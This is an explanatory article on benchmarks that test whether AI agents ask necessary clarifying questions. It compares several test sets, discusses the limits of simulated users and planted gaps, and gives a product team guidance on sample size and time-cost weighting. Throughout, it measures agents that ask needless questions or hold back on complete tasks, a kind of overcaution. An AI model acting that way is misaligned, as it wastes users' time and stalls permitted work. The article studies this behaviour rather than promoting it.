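| Test | How it catches needless questions or refusals | What happens when the agent asks |
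|---|---|---|
| Ambig-SWE (2025) | Complete versions of the same reports | A model answers from the full report or says it doesn't know |
| LHAW (February 2026) | Tasks where agents can infer the missing detail | A model answers only about removed details |
| ClarEval (2026) | It measures delay, but has no complete tasks | A script supplies prepared answers |
| HiL-Bench (April 2026) | Precision, within tasks that have gaps | A model returns a stored answer or "irrelevant question" |
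| DiscoBench (June 2026) | Search steps with no ambiguity | A model gives a prepared clue |
| AgentAbstain (July 2026) | A matching task where acting is right | The question counts as holding back |

Unlike people, these simulated users reply immediately, never tire, and know the exact answer to every planted gap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues accept that their simulated user may be too cooperative, and Tao and colleagues say that theirs may not capture how varied and unpredictable people are. Real users also give wrong answers, as they did in the shopping study by Zou, Kanoulas and Liu. If 15% of answers were wrong, an agent that asked a perfect question about each of a task's four gaps would get four correct answers only 52% of the time.

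In some ways, though, a simulated user is less helpful than a person. In a check against human judgements, the model that matches questions to gaps in HiL-Bench rejected about one in 11 valid questions. It also rejects broad questions, which a colleague might answer by volunteering what the agent needs. *π-Bench* (2026) tests personal assistants with a simulated user who supplies whatever the assistant fails to ask about, which is closer to how people behave when they see a draft that isn't what they wanted. An assistant gets the same credit for correctly inferring a need as for asking about it. However, this approach best suits tasks where a mistake is easy to fix.

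The choice of user simulator can change the results considerably, as happened in CIGAsk's training when a weaker model played the user. A team should therefore try at least two simulators and check that its conclusions hold with each.

Planted gaps also differ from natural ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real reports with missing information contained more error messages and code snippets than the reports the researchers had shortened. HiL-Bench leaves out gaps that a sensible guess would fill, which may be the most common kind in everyday requests, so its scores measure how agents handle serious gaps, not how often they fail in ordinary use. Wen and colleagues started from real questions, and GPT-4o could barely tell their rewritten questions from the human ones (58% and 54% correct in two tests, where guessing would give 50%), but the real questions came from only three people.

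Prompts can also reveal that the test is about asking. *ClarEval* tells every agent to seek clarification, so it measures how well agents ask when told to. Even a tool named "ask_human" is a hint, although many agents ignored it. The fairest test uses the prompt and tools of the finished product.

None of these tests assigns a value to the user's time. Pu and colleagues report how much each question improved the result, but leave a full comparison of benefits and drawbacks to later work.

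### A test set for a product team

A team can start with 100 pairs of tasks based on real requests that users have agreed to share. The best source is a user's first request together with the version she settled on after correcting the assistant, because comparing the two shows what people leave out. The final version becomes the complete task, and the team gives the missing detail to the simulator.

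The team can add two groups of tasks in which a question counts as needless: 20 in which the assistant can look up the missing detail, such as the dates of a trip in the user's calendar, and 20 in which a wrong guess is easy to undo. As in training, the simulator should be uncooperative in some runs. The team should also put about 30 of the assistant's questions to real users and check whether those users supply the missing detail as often as the simulator does.

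With 100 tasks that have gaps, a measured asking rate of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With 25 tasks, the margin would be 18 points. Running each task three times helps a little, but three runs of one task tend to have the same result, so they add less information than three different tasks would.

Comparing two versions of the assistant on the same tasks is more efficient than giving each version different ones. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

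*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*²

where *d* is the share of tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails, and *g* is the overall gain. Suppose the new version fixes 20% of the tasks and breaks 5%. Then *d* is 0.25, *g* is 0.15, and the team needs about 85 tasks. With different tasks for each version, it would need about 150 for each to detect a rise from 60% to 75%.

Detecting a small gain takes far more tasks, about 470 if the new version fixes 10% of them and breaks 5%. Even the 263 pairs in AgentAbstain weren't enough to distinguish its two best models, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −7.2 to +5.5 points.

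The team should also adjust the results for how often real requests have gaps. Suppose the old version asks about gaps 60% of the time and asks needlessly in 5% of complete tasks, while the new one asks about gaps 75% of the time and asks needlessly in 20% of complete tasks. A missed gap wastes 20 minutes, and a question takes 1.5 minutes. The table gives the total time lost over 1,000 tasks.

| Share of tasks with a gap | Old version | New version |
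|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 4,488 minutes | 3,213 minutes |
| 5%, as real use might be | 516 minutes | 591 minutes |

The new version does clearly better in the test but would waste more of users' time in the product. To find out which row is closer to the truth, the team can randomly sample a few hundred real requests and have people count how many lack information that only the user could supply.
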